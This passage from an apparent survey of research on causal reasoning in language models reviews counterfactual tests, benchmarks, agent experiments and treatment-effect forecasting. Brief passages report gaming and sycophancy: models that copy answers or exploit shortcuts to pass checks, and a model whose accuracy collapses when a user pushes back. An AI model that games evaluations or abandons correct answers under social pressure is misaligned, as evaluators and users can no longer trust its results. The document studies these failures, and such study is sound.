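| Same case, Y set from outside | 1 | 3 |
| Same case, X was higher | 2 | 4 |
| Same case, X and Y's chance term were both a little higher | 1.5 | 3.5 |
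| A new case in which we learn that Y is 3 | 1.5 on average | 4.5 on average |

Setting Y gives one answer, while backtracking gives infinitely many unless we add a rule for choosing among them. Backtracking also differs from observing because it uses information from the original case, including the −1 in Z. If we learn that Y is 3 in a new case, we can't infer anything about that term.

People use both readings, and von Kügelgen and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which context determined which one people chose. They also quote Woodward, who thinks backtracking is right for diagnosis, where we ask how the past must have differed, and the other reading is right for asking what causes what. So a model that backtracks on an ambiguous question has not failed a test of causal reasoning. If it answers that the stock would be safe because no burglars would have come, it may still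 be correct about what the alarm does. The coin toss removes the ambiguity by supplying an ordinary reason for the alarm's silence.

When we hold the past fixed, we assume that the alarm could have been silent without any earlier difference that affects the stock except through the alarm. A different coin toss is an earlier difference, but we can ignore it because it affects the stock only through the alarm. We also assume that the rest of the scenario works as before, so the guard doesn't start making rounds on nights when the alarm is off.

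Strictly speaking, Albert's procedure for the walk on the beach also backtracks, since it keeps the laws of motion and lets the microscopic past vary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues list Loewer among the philosophers who favour this option. The disagreement hardly matters for burglar alarms, because the large-scale records of the past barely change.

### Making a change and undoing it

Writing scenarios with known answers is slow. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a check called double counterfactual consistency, which needs only a few worked examples. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. It passes if its first and last answers match. The researchers don't score the second answer.

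For instance, a baker has 24 rolls and sells 10, leaving 14. If she sells 15 instead, 9 are left. Restoring the original sale brings the answer back to 14.

Lin and colleagues tried this on six open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families, with 3 to about 14 billion parameters. On school word problems, most models were right more often than they were consistent, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had memorised answers. On puzzles about short computer programs, models were generally consistent more often than they were right, and on competition mathematics both accuracy and consistency were low. The researchers also used the check as a filter, sampling repeatedly until the two answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. With this filter, most models did better on word problems with an added condition, but results on altered programs were mixed.

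A model that ignored the change and answered 14 all three times would pass. So would a model that worked out the altered problem as 200 and then copied its first answer. The last question has the same content as the first, so a model can answer it without having understood the altered version, although Lin and colleagues write that the last answer depends on the middle one being correct.

In their standard set-up, the model writes all three answers in one continuous text, so the first is visible when it writes the others. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained to pass could learn to give matching answers because they earn a reward, and they suggest running the steps separately where this matters. That would make copying harder but wouldn't catch a model that ignores the change and answers 14 every time. An easy improvement would be to include changes that must alter the answer,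 and fail any model whose middle answer stays the same.

Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model that is bad at editing questions may still be able to identify causes. In several of the examples the researchers examined, the model changed the question correctly but did not undo the change properly. One small Llama model treated 55 as being at least 63, and later repeated its change when it should have reversed it.

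The check also doesn't test whether a model can distinguish observing a value from setting it. In a word problem about rolls, the same number remain on the shelf whether we learn that the baker sold 15 or make her sell 15, because there is no confounder. A model could therefore legitimately pass every time and still mistake a correlation for a cause, for example by recommending mouthwash to prevent cancer.

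### Neuron diagrams

Philosophers who study backup causes often draw neuron diagrams, in which circles stand for events and lines show which events trigger or block others. Vervoort and Nikolaev turned 25 of these diagrams into text. Each prompt contained rules such as "If D would occur at t2, E would occur at t3", a description of what happened at the start, and questions about whether the last event occurred and what caused or prevented it.

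| Model | Right causes | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 | 11 | 12 |

GPT-4's row isn't comparable with the other three because GPT-4 could write out its reasoning, while the other models had to answer in a sentence or two and name only the earliest causes. Each row comes from a single pass through the diagrams. Gemini's 14 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate between about 37% and 73%. Vervoort and Nikolaev present the results as an illustration of a method, and all four models are now old.

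The standard for a right answer is also unusual because it rests on philosophers' intuitions and on a definition of cause that the researchers found by testing candidates on these same diagrams. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would have changed without it, as long as any backup route it was blocking stays blocked.

A smaller follow-up is more useful here because it combined causal claims with interventions. After Gemini named the causes in nine of the diagrams, the researchers told it that an outside intervention had prevented or produced an event in the middle, and asked whether the final event still occurred. For seven diagrams, they also asked how to bring about the opposite result. Gemini got 20 of the 25 answers right. Its correct answers left the events before the intervention unchanged, so they didn't involve backtracking.

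In the published answers, Gemini named the right causes and correctly predicted the effect of the intervention for five of the nine diagrams. For two others, it predicted the effect correctly but listed an event that wasn't a cause. For the remaining two, it named the right causes but predicted the wrong effect.

One of those two is the backup case described earlier, in which C triggers E through D and stops A from triggering E through B. Gemini correctly answered that C caused E. When the researchers added an outside intervention that prevented D, Gemini answered that E would still occur because A would trigger B. But C still happens and blocks B, so E doesn't occur. Gemini apparently treated removing D as if it also removed C.

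Nine diagrams are far too few to estimate how often claims and predictions disagree. The researchers also asked the questions in the same conversation as the explanation, and they told Gemini the correct answer to the previous question before asking how to reverse a result. When they reworded the prompts for nine diagrams, they called the deviations small, though Gemini went from right to wrong on one diagram and from right to partly wrong on another. Replacing the letters with invented words like "Aness" made no difference.

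### Comparing a stated graph with the model's own answers

Few studies compare the causal graph a model states with the same model's answers about interventions. The nine diagrams come close, and several larger studies cover part of the comparison.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six leading models open questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Another model, GPT-5.4, turned each explanation into a graph and checked whether the explanation supported every causal arrow. The share of weak answers that failed to keep to their own premise ranged from 14.5% for GPT-5.5 to 38.8% for Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Double counterfactual consistency can't detect this failure. But GPT-5.4 checked each arrow only against the text it came from, so a model could write a coherent account of a world without smartphones and then contradict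 it when asked about one of the links, without lowering its score.

*Nuance Matters* (2024) tested models on their own causal statements. It had 21 models write intermediate steps between a cause and an effect, deliberately varying how strongly each step supported the link, and then rank what they had written. The rankings often failed to match the intended differences. However, ranking is a judgement about wording, and none of the models had to predict what would follow from a change.

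Another approach is to replace the causal graph a model is given and see whether its answers change to match. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), a model had to judge a causal hypothesis from a graph. Swapping in a different graph changed Qwen3.5-27B's answers to match the new one in 173 of 192 cases, while writing the same graph differently changed the answer in 2. In both comparisons, the model saw only the graph and the hypothesis, without the original description of the problem. The result therefore shows that a graph can guide a model's answers when the model has no other information, but not whether the graph would still do so alongside a description. The graphs came from a solver, not from the model's own explanation.

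*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) may supply the best tool for the full comparison, although it has a different purpose. Its language model only answers yes-or-no questions about whether one variable changes when we set another, and a separate program works out which causal graph fits the answers. Someone could ask the same model to draw its own graph in another conversation and compare the two graphs.

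The warehouse has four variables (burglars, alarm, guard and stock), so we can ask twelve questions about whether setting one can change another. If the model's graph runs from burglars to alarm to guard to stock, and also directly from burglars to stock, it should answer yes to six questions and no to six. Answering yes every time would match the graph on half of them, so agreement has to be well above 50% to suggest that the answers follow the graph. Some arrows need an extra question. For example, to test whether burglars can bring the guard without the alarm in the model's account, we have to ask what happens if the alarm is switched off and burglars are then sent in.

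## Results on scenarios with a known right answer

When a program generates a scenario from a causal model, it can also compute the right answer, so researchers can score thousands of replies automatically. In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released two such benchmarks (shared sets of test questions), Corr2Cause and CLadder. In most early tests, models answered without writing out any working. Newer reasoning models are trained to write out long working first, which changes the results a great deal.

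### Which claims follow from correlations

Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. A program lists the possible causal graphs for a few variables, works out which variables each graph makes independent, and groups the graphs that imply the same pattern of independence (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025, *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*). A question describes the pattern in words and proposes a claim, such as that A directly causes B. The claim is valid only if it holds in every graph in the group.

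In the smoker's-breath example, breath (A), smoking (B) and cancer (C) are all correlated, but A and C are independent among people with the same value of B. Three graphs fit: B causes both A and C, A causes B and B causes C, or C causes B and B causes A. The last graph reverses the arrow from B to C, so the claim that B causes C is invalid, even though smoking does cause cancer. If A and C were each correlated with B but not with each other, only a graph with arrows from A and C into B would fit, and the claim that A causes B would be valid.

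About 15% of the claims in Corr2Cause are valid, judging by how often a random "yes" is right. A model that rejected every claim would be right about 85% of the time, so researchers use an F1 score, which combines the share of accepted claims that are valid with the share of valid claims that the model accepts. Random guessing scores 20, and GPT-4 scored 29. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that the original study tested 17 models and none did well. Further training on Corr2Cause questions raised the score of RoBERTa, an older language model, to 95, but it fell to 55 when the researchers paraphrased the questions. GPT-3's score after the same kind of training fell from 86 to 47 when they renamed the variables. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) concludes that such training helped only with questions like those the models had seen.

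Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar gave the task to two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, in a prompt that listed the steps of a standard algorithm for it. The models scored 66 and 65. When the researchers split the algorithm over four prompts, the scores rose to 84 and 80. The variables are letters, so the models couldn't have relied on facts about the real world to answer. But the prompts supplied the method, so we don't know whether the models would have found it themselves.

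### CLadder and its shortcuts

A program generates each CLadder question by picking a causal graph, a set of probabilities, a story and one of ten question types, which cover all three of Pearl's levels. In one question, an alarm rings for 66% of people who drink coffee and 42% of people who don't, and the task is to judge whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. Every answer is yes or no. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) cites results from the original tests, in which GPT-4 got 62% right and the first LLaMA model 44%.

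In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used the same program to generate 9,866 new questions. They also trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features such as question length, whether the question contains the word "increase", and which of the first two probabilities is larger.

| | All questions | Counterfactuals with fixed rules | Choosing the right comparison |
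|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87% | 49% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 62% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 76% | 62% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 81% | 70% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning | 84% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 94% | 93% | 92% |

The counterfactual questions with fixed rules resemble the firing squad example. The questions about choosing a comparison resemble the drug trial with 700 patients, where comparing people within each blood-pressure group gave a different answer from comparing them overall. There are only 74 questions about choosing a comparison, so small differences in that column mean little.

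The classifier does so well because CLadder's questions contain shortcuts. In most questions about the effect of a treatment, the first two probabilities give the answer, even if the question lists seven. The coffee question can be answered without knowing the difference between observing and setting, because the larger number gives the answer either way. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that got 52% of all questions right, got 88% of these right. For one other kind of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording is "does affect" or "does not affect".

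Language models can pick up such shortcuts quickly. Clarke and colleagues trained four small open models on public CLadder questions. After 2,000 examples, all four scored above 80%, up from between 52% and 64%. Copies of CLadder have been widespread online since 2023, so the researchers think leading models most likely learned the same patterns in training.

That explanation doesn't cover every kind of question. On counterfactuals with fixed rules, the classifier did no better than a coin toss, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94% right. A large model may have found subtler patterns, but nobody has identified any that would produce that score.

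Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background or the description of the causal graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 points. When the researchers removed probabilities that the calculation requires, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the models weren't doing the causal reasoning in the first place. But sensible guessing would also beat chance when numbers are missing. Suppose one of two probabilities is missing and the other is 90%. If the missing one is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, there is a 90% chance that it is smaller. Averaged over all values of the known probability, guessing the more likely order is right 75% of the time. Even when all the numbers are removed, common sense about the story can still help.

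Their results from deleting a single word are more worrying. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but got it wrong nearly every time after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". On an almost identical question with different variables, it was right in only 8% of runs. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 gets 99% of questions of this kind right, so the fragility is probably limited to answers without reasoning.

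Every leading model also scored about 50% on CounterBench, a separate yes/no benchmark of counterfactuals about abstract variables, and reasoning made no difference. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79% there. These results are evidence against the models having a general skill at counterfactuals. Still, it is odd that a model that gets 94% of CLadder's fixed-rule counterfactuals right does no better than chance on similar questions. Differences in how the two benchmarks pose or mark questions could be part of the reason.

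### False claims that look plausible

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,147 cases as short stories from medicine, sport, history and other fields. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they also tend to have more experience and better training. A model that attributes their scores to the ball has mistaken a correlation for an effect. The researchers tested six models on 1,360 cases where a correlation suggests a false causal claim.

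The right answer is always "no", so a model that rejected every causal claim would get a perfect score. A separate set of 100 cases helps check for this, because half of its claims are valid, backed for example by a randomized trial or a lottery.

| Model | False claims accepted (of 1,360) | Valid claims accepted (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17.3% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.1% | not tested |
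| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 1.5% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | not tested | 40% |

GPT-5.2 has the most convincing pair of results. It accepted about 50 of the 1,360 false claims and 45 of the 50 valid ones, so it wasn't just rejecting everything. But with only 50 valid claims tested, its true acceptance rate for them could be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. It might also have learned the useful but shallow rule that phrases like "randomly assigned" go with valid claims.

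Claude Sonnet 3.5's 1.5% is harder to interpret. Two other Claude models rejected many valid claims, and Sonnet 3.5 may have the same tendency. Sonnet 3.5 also helped vet the benchmark's cases during construction, so the benchmark's answers may be biased towards its judgements.

In another 1,000 cases, Geng and colleagues compared what models said about the evidence with their final verdicts. Five models named the flaw in the evidence in 77% to 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases, they named the flaw and then gave a verdict that didn't follow from it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this in 55% of cases, yet it accepted only 1.5% of false claims in another test. The cases or the scoring must differ a lot between the two tests, so I would not use either number to predict how often a model endorses false claims in ordinary use.

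A model can also change its verdict when a user disagrees, even if the evidence hasn't changed. On 304 cases, this pressure reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 97% to 27% and GPT-5.2's from 88% to 85%.

### Replacing familiar names

Models could still be getting many questions about smoking or vaccines right from memory. Yu and Zhou therefore replaced the variable names in CLadder questions with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂, but kept the numbers and the causal graph. They tested five small open models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of Pearl's levels.

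| Kind of question | Original names | Placeholders | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 50.8% | 51.2% | +0.4 |
| Interventional | 61.8% | 54.2% | −7.6 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% | −2.7 |

The models' scores on observational questions were already at chance, so they had no room to fall even if the models relied on familiar words there too. Comparing them with the scores on interventional questions therefore gives very weak evidence that the models relied on familiar words only for questions that go beyond correlation.

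The drop on interventional questions is more informative. It was largest for stories with well-known effects, at 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking, and it disappeared or reversed for stories about things like water. This suggests the models had been using remembered facts. Nine larger open models also lost 6.7 points on average. However, all these models had to answer immediately, because Yu and Zhou either scored their first token or told them to output only the answer.

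Some of the drop comes from placeholders garbling the questions. In one published example, "drug treatment" becomes "X₁ X₂" and "freckles" becomes "X₃", but the final question is about the chance of X₂ rather than freckles. Another has data on how often an alarm rings for people who "drink coffee", but its question is about the effect of "X₂ coffee". A careful reader could get these wrong too. Yu and Zhou argue that bad grammar can't be the main cause, because placeholders made no difference to CLadder questions that already used invented words. But most models were already near chance on those questions, so their scores had little room to fall.

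The researchers also tested the models on two benchmarks of everyday causal reasoning, CRASS and e-CARE, this time replacing every noun. Scores dropped much more, by an average of 30 and 18 points respectively for the nine larger models. These drops don't show that the models reasoned badly, because replacing every noun removes facts that the questions depend on. Suppose a question asks what would have happened if a glass had fallen on a pillow instead of a stone floor. If "glass", "pillow" and "floor" all become placeholders, even a perfect reasoner can't say whether anything would have broken.

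Reasoning seems to reduce the dependence on names. DeepSeek-R1 lost 3.2 points on CLadder's interventional questions, though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. Clarke and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, with reasoning, correctly answered 94.1% of the CLadder questions that use invented words, compared with 94.2% of an ordinary set and 95.2% of a set where the effects contradict common sense. If it had relied on remembered facts about the variables, it should have scored far lower on the last set. However, all three sets share sentence templates, so the result doesn't rule out other shortcuts in CLadder.

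### Stories told out of order

The benchmarks so far mostly present their facts in a convenient order. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses stories that tell a chain of events backwards. In one, a fundraiser succeeded because of a wine tasting, which took place because of an art exhibition. The causal order is clear to people, as three graduate students recovered it from more than 98% of 150 sampled stories.

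GPT-4o did well when a story presented events in causal order. When a story presented them in reverse, the model often mistook the earlier-mentioned event for the cause, and long stories made this worse. Asking it to reason step by step or showing it worked examples made little difference.

GPT-4o also answered from its general knowledge instead of the story. The researchers built chains of causal relations from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims taken from the web, and asked whether one event in a chain caused another. In some chains, the implied answer conflicted with the model's general knowledge, as when erosion of a stream bank led to higher prices.

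| | Asked directly | Asked to reason step by step | Answer read off the model's own graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated stories, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Generated stories, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Sentences from the web, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

Both problems went away when the model drew the causal graph of the whole story and a program then read the answer off the graph. The graphs were as accurate for stories told backwards as for stories told forwards. But when the model answered the question itself, given both the story and its graph, the improvement on backward stories disappeared. So GPT-4o could state the right causal structure and still contradict it when asked about a single pair of events, which a test of the graphs alone would not have shown.

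The marking rule may exaggerate the conflict results. It assumes that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, which isn't always true. If a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves her life, few people would say that the boulder caused her survival. A program that follows arrows through a graph makes the same assumption, but a model that answers "no" may be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. This assumption can't explain the trouble with backward stories, since the rule is the same in both directions.

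The models in these experiments date from 2024, and none had the reasoning training that came later. Newer results on surprising facts are mixed. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions about the effects of policies. They were right on 69% of counter-intuitive findings and 68% of obvious ones, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-5.2 did best, while GPT-4.1 scored only 43% on the counter-intuitive findings.

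### Training on causal questions

If models make mistakes because they lack practice, training should help, but the improvement may not spread far. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with training a model to give the right answer directly. In the reinforcement learning, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely.

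Each question described a causal graph of ten yes-or-no variables, gave all its probabilities, and asked for a probability after an observation, an intervention, or a counterfactual change. The answer had to be correct to about two decimal places. The variables had no real-world names, so familiar facts didn't help.

When the prompt specifies the full causal model, interventional questions are usually easier than observational ones. To find the risk of cancer if we gave everyone smoker's breath, we only need to average the known risks over smokers and non-smokers. To find the risk for a stranger who has smoker's breath, we must first work out from the breath how likely they are to smoke. Interventional questions are normally hard because observations alone don't reveal an intervention's effects, but here the prompt supplies the missing information.

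Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. For the two larger models, reinforcement learning beat direct-answer training on questions at the observational and interventional levels. It also generalized better to levels that were missing from the training questions. Even before any of this training, the largest model did better at the observational and interventional levels by reasoning than it did after being trained to answer directly.

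The researchers used another model, o4-mini, to look for errors in the models' written reasoning. The two larger models made fewer errors after reinforcement learning, including fewer cases of treating an intervention as an observation. One of the researchers checked 30 of o4-mini's judgements and agreed with 25.

The smallest model instead learned to stop calculating step by step and guess, because its calculations had rarely been right. Models of every size struggled with counterfactual questions, and direct-answer training did better on these. No model the researchers examined tried to infer the hidden chance factors from what had happened and apply them to the altered case, and hints in the prompt barely helped.

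*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) isolates the same difficulty using computer code. To answer each counterfactual question, the model must infer a hidden value from what the program did, whereas the matching interventional question includes that value. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and o4-mini, were nearly perfect on the interventional questions but got less than half of the counterfactual ones right. If CLadder's fixed-rule counterfactuals require little inference of this kind, scores on them may overstate what newer models can do. GPT-5.2 scored only 59.5% on 200 of CausalT5k's 1,241 counterfactual cases, where "it depends" is sometimes the right answer.

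Reinforcement learning can thus teach a language model a rule for handling interventions that works on new graphs. But those graphs came from the same generator as the training graphs, and each prompt contained the whole causal model. These experiments don't show that such training helps when the language model has to find out what causes what.

### Agents that run their own experiments

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave language models that task in *ACED*. Their ACED-Bench (Active Causal Evidence and Decision Benchmark) has two parts. In ACED-Repair, the output of a system such as a greenhouse or data centre has dropped. The agent can run up to 15 experiments on about 25 controls and must then recommend a fix and explain the cause. The story sounds realistic, but a program assigns each control's causal role at random, so knowing about real greenhouses hardly helps. A hidden causal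 model generates the result of every experiment and scores the recommended fix.

In some worlds, a confounder makes a control look harmful when turning it up would help, so an agent that relied only on the correlation would turn it down. GPT-6 Astra repaired 56% of these worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol 39% and Claude Opus 5.5 38%.

Across all the worlds, GPT-6 Astra found a working fix 53% of the time and gave both a working fix and an adequate explanation 43% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol did both 32% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 17% of the time. A scripted procedure that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found a working fix about 51% of the time, nearly matching the best agent, but it explained the cause poorly. The correlations gave the procedure a useful starting point, and the experiments corrected many of its mistakes.

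Agents that tested a working fix almost always recommended it, but only 55% of working fixes came with a correct causal account. To be correct, an account had to identify the signal of the hidden cause, the misleading correlations, and the direction in which each important control acts. An agent can therefore learn from an experiment which fix works and still be wrong about why. Scoring only the recommendation or only the explanation would either hide that error or give the agent too little credit for finding the fix.

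The agents failed for different reasons. The two GPT-6 models tested a relevant control in the helpful direction in about 90% of their investigations, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so only 44% of the time. The GPT-6 models often missed the right dose or a second control they needed. No model repaired more than 6% of the worlds with two independent causes. Agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its rate of fixing and explaining rose from 41% to 56%.

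The other part, ACED-Query, states the causal question, so the agent only has to gather and interpret the evidence. On simple yes/no questions about effects and probabilities, nine of 17 models reached at least 96% in some set-up. On harder questions and decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94%, whereas it scored 49% on a larger set of similar tasks when it had to guess without data. The strongest models can evidently use interventional data when told what to find out, but choosing the experiments is much harder for them.

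These worlds are synthetic. InterveneBench (Shaojie Shi et al., 2026) instead tests how models reason about interventions and design causal studies for real social systems.

### The first two predictions

If a model only compressed correlations, it would give the same answer whether a fact was observed or set by an intervention. Few of these studies score matched pairs of questions that differ only in this respect, so the evidence is indirect. When models answer immediately, the results vary by model. On CLadder's questions about estimating an effect, GPT-4o chose the right comparison 35% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning chose it 95% of the time. Because CLadder is public, familiarity with its questions may explain some of the improvement.

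The prediction fails for strong models when they reason before answering. I give most weight to ACED, since its agents had to collect their own data in worlds where causal roles were random. An agent with only a summary of correlations could not repair a world where the correlation points in the wrong direction, and GPT-6 Astra repaired more than half of such worlds. The Qwen result is further evidence, because training reduced the models' confusion between observing a variable and setting it on graphs they had never seen. In both cases the models had evidence to work from, so neither result shows that a model draws this distinction when it explains something from memory.

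Many of the answers that models give immediately fit the other prediction, that models will fail without familiar wording. Open models lost about seven points when placeholders replaced CLadder's names, although faulty questions inflate that figure. On sentences from the web, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% to 52% when a story conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

Reasoning models do much better than other models when the wording is unfamiliar. They handled Corr2Cause's lettered variables once they had a method to follow, and GPT-5.5 did as well with CLadder's invented words as with ordinary ones. Prompting a model to reason step by step is different from training it to, and GPT-4o gained only about five points from such a prompt on those conflicting stories. A good next test would give current reasoning models long stories that tell events in reverse order and contradict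 common sense, with invented names for the events, and ask what would follow if someone prevented one of them.

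## Results on real populations and randomized experiments

A randomized experiment measures an intervention's effect, whereas the writer of an invented scenario decides it. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment or control group, so the difference between the groups' average outcomes estimates the treatment effect without assuming a causal graph.

A model can't have memorised results that first appeared after its training ended, but results often circulate in talks and drafts before publication. The model may also have read about similar experiments, such as earlier trials of cash payments when it is predicting a new one. Using them is legitimate because they are evidence about interventions. Every experiment measures its effect with some error, so a good forecast can look bad by chance.

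### Ranking effects and sizing them

The best-known study of this kind appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Ashwini Ashokkumar, a psychology researcher at Harvard, and her colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants. They described hypothetical respondents to GPT-4, showed it the messages from each experiment, and asked how those people would answer. They then predicted each effect by subtracting the simulated control group's answers from the simulated treatment group's.

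The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not appeared in print or online before GPT-4's training cutoff. It was lower for a separate set of 606 effects from 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many treatments at once), but pooled expert forecasts were no more accurate there.

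GPT-4 was much worse at the size of the effects. The economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary that it put them at around twice their real size. A correlation doesn't penalise this. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. But for any true effect τ,

(2τ − τ)² = (0 − τ)²

so by squared error, a model that ranks every effect correctly and doubles each one does exactly as badly as a forecast of no effect. Halving the forecasts would fix them, provided someone knew in advance that they needed halving.

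Other simulations also predict the direction of effects better than the details. *The AI interviewer* cites a study that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. In one, people choose between responses to an epidemic after reading about either lives saved or lives lost. The simulated individuals matched the human pattern in all three experiments. When they deliberated in groups, the effect had the right direction in five of six comparisons, but random guessing would do at least that well 11% of the time. The human results also date from 2022, so GPT-4o could have read them.

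### Forecasting from the plan of a trial

A researcher can also ask a model directly how large an effect will be, without simulating people. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, based questions on the plans that economists file publicly before they know their results. One question is how much a pricing experiment would change the probability that a shop visitor buys something.

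Two language models drafted and checked the questions from the plans alone. Each forecasting model then read the plan and forecast a number without web access. Vivalt compared each model's forecasts with papers that first appeared after that model's reported cutoff date. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest of the six models, that left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026.

To compare effects on wages with effects on purchases, Vivalt divided each effect by the standard deviation of its outcome. Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. For something that half of people do, 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.7 percentage points.

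Some of the remaining error isn't the model's fault. With 400 people in each group, an experiment's estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 standard deviations, so even a forecast of the exact true effect would have an expected squared error of 0.005. Where a paper's standard errors were available, Vivalt subtracted this part:

adjusted error = average of [(forecast − reported effect)² − (standard error)²]

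| Forecast | Mean squared error (862 questions) | Adjusted for sampling error (538 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

GPT-6 Astra's error is 47% lower than that of always predicting zero, or 62% lower after the adjustment. The doubling is also gone, as a line fitted to its forecasts and the reported effects has a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be ideal. The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Each gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for every model except GPT-5.1, they did so between 75% and 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors.

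Leaked results could explain the models' accuracy, so Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had surfaced earlier and asked the models whether they recalled any results. The models recalled some results from the excluded papers but none from the remaining ones, which suggests that asking can detect at least some leakage. The forecasts still beat the average of other papers after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those a model had forecast best. This is a good check because leakage should make a few papers suspiciously easy to forecast.

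The sample is effectively smaller than 862 questions, because questions from the same paper are related and a few badly forecast papers account for much of the error. Leaving out any single paper moves GPT-6 Astra's error to between 0.018 and 0.022. Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better when plans were longer, so experiments with vague plans may be harder to predict.

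### Swapping the drug

A forecaster might beat these benchmarks while using little information about the treatment. For example, new drugs usually do at least as well as a placebo, so predicting a modest benefit every time would often be about right. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026), which covers 7,207 registered trials, checks for this by changing only the drug. The replacement was loratadine, an allergy medicine, in trials for heart and metabolic disease, and ezetimibe, which lowers cholesterol, in the other trials.

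The predicted effects shrank, which would not have happened if the predictions had ignored the drug. They shrank about twice as much in trials against a placebo as they did overall. When a trial compared the drug with another active drug and the original prediction was a benefit, the new prediction moved towards harm. That is the right direction, since a patient who gets an allergy pill instead of a heart drug will probably do worse. However, the predictions missed one threshold that the researchers had set beforehand, so part of each prediction may have had little to do with the drug.

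Larger models predicted effects better, and the skill of two of the smaller ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, was barely detectable. The check for memorisation is also weak, because only Llama had enough trials that finished after its training (217 comparisons), and its result on them was positive but compatible with no skill.

### Realistic people and wrong effects

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found a much less favourable result with small models. The data came from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions about climate change, or none. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a task through which participants could have up to eight trees planted, each expressed on a scale from 0 to 100.

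GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku each received a real participant's profile, followed by any intervention that person had been given, and predicted the participant's answers. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two kinds of regression to the same profiles.

| | Average error on a person's answer | Average error on a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
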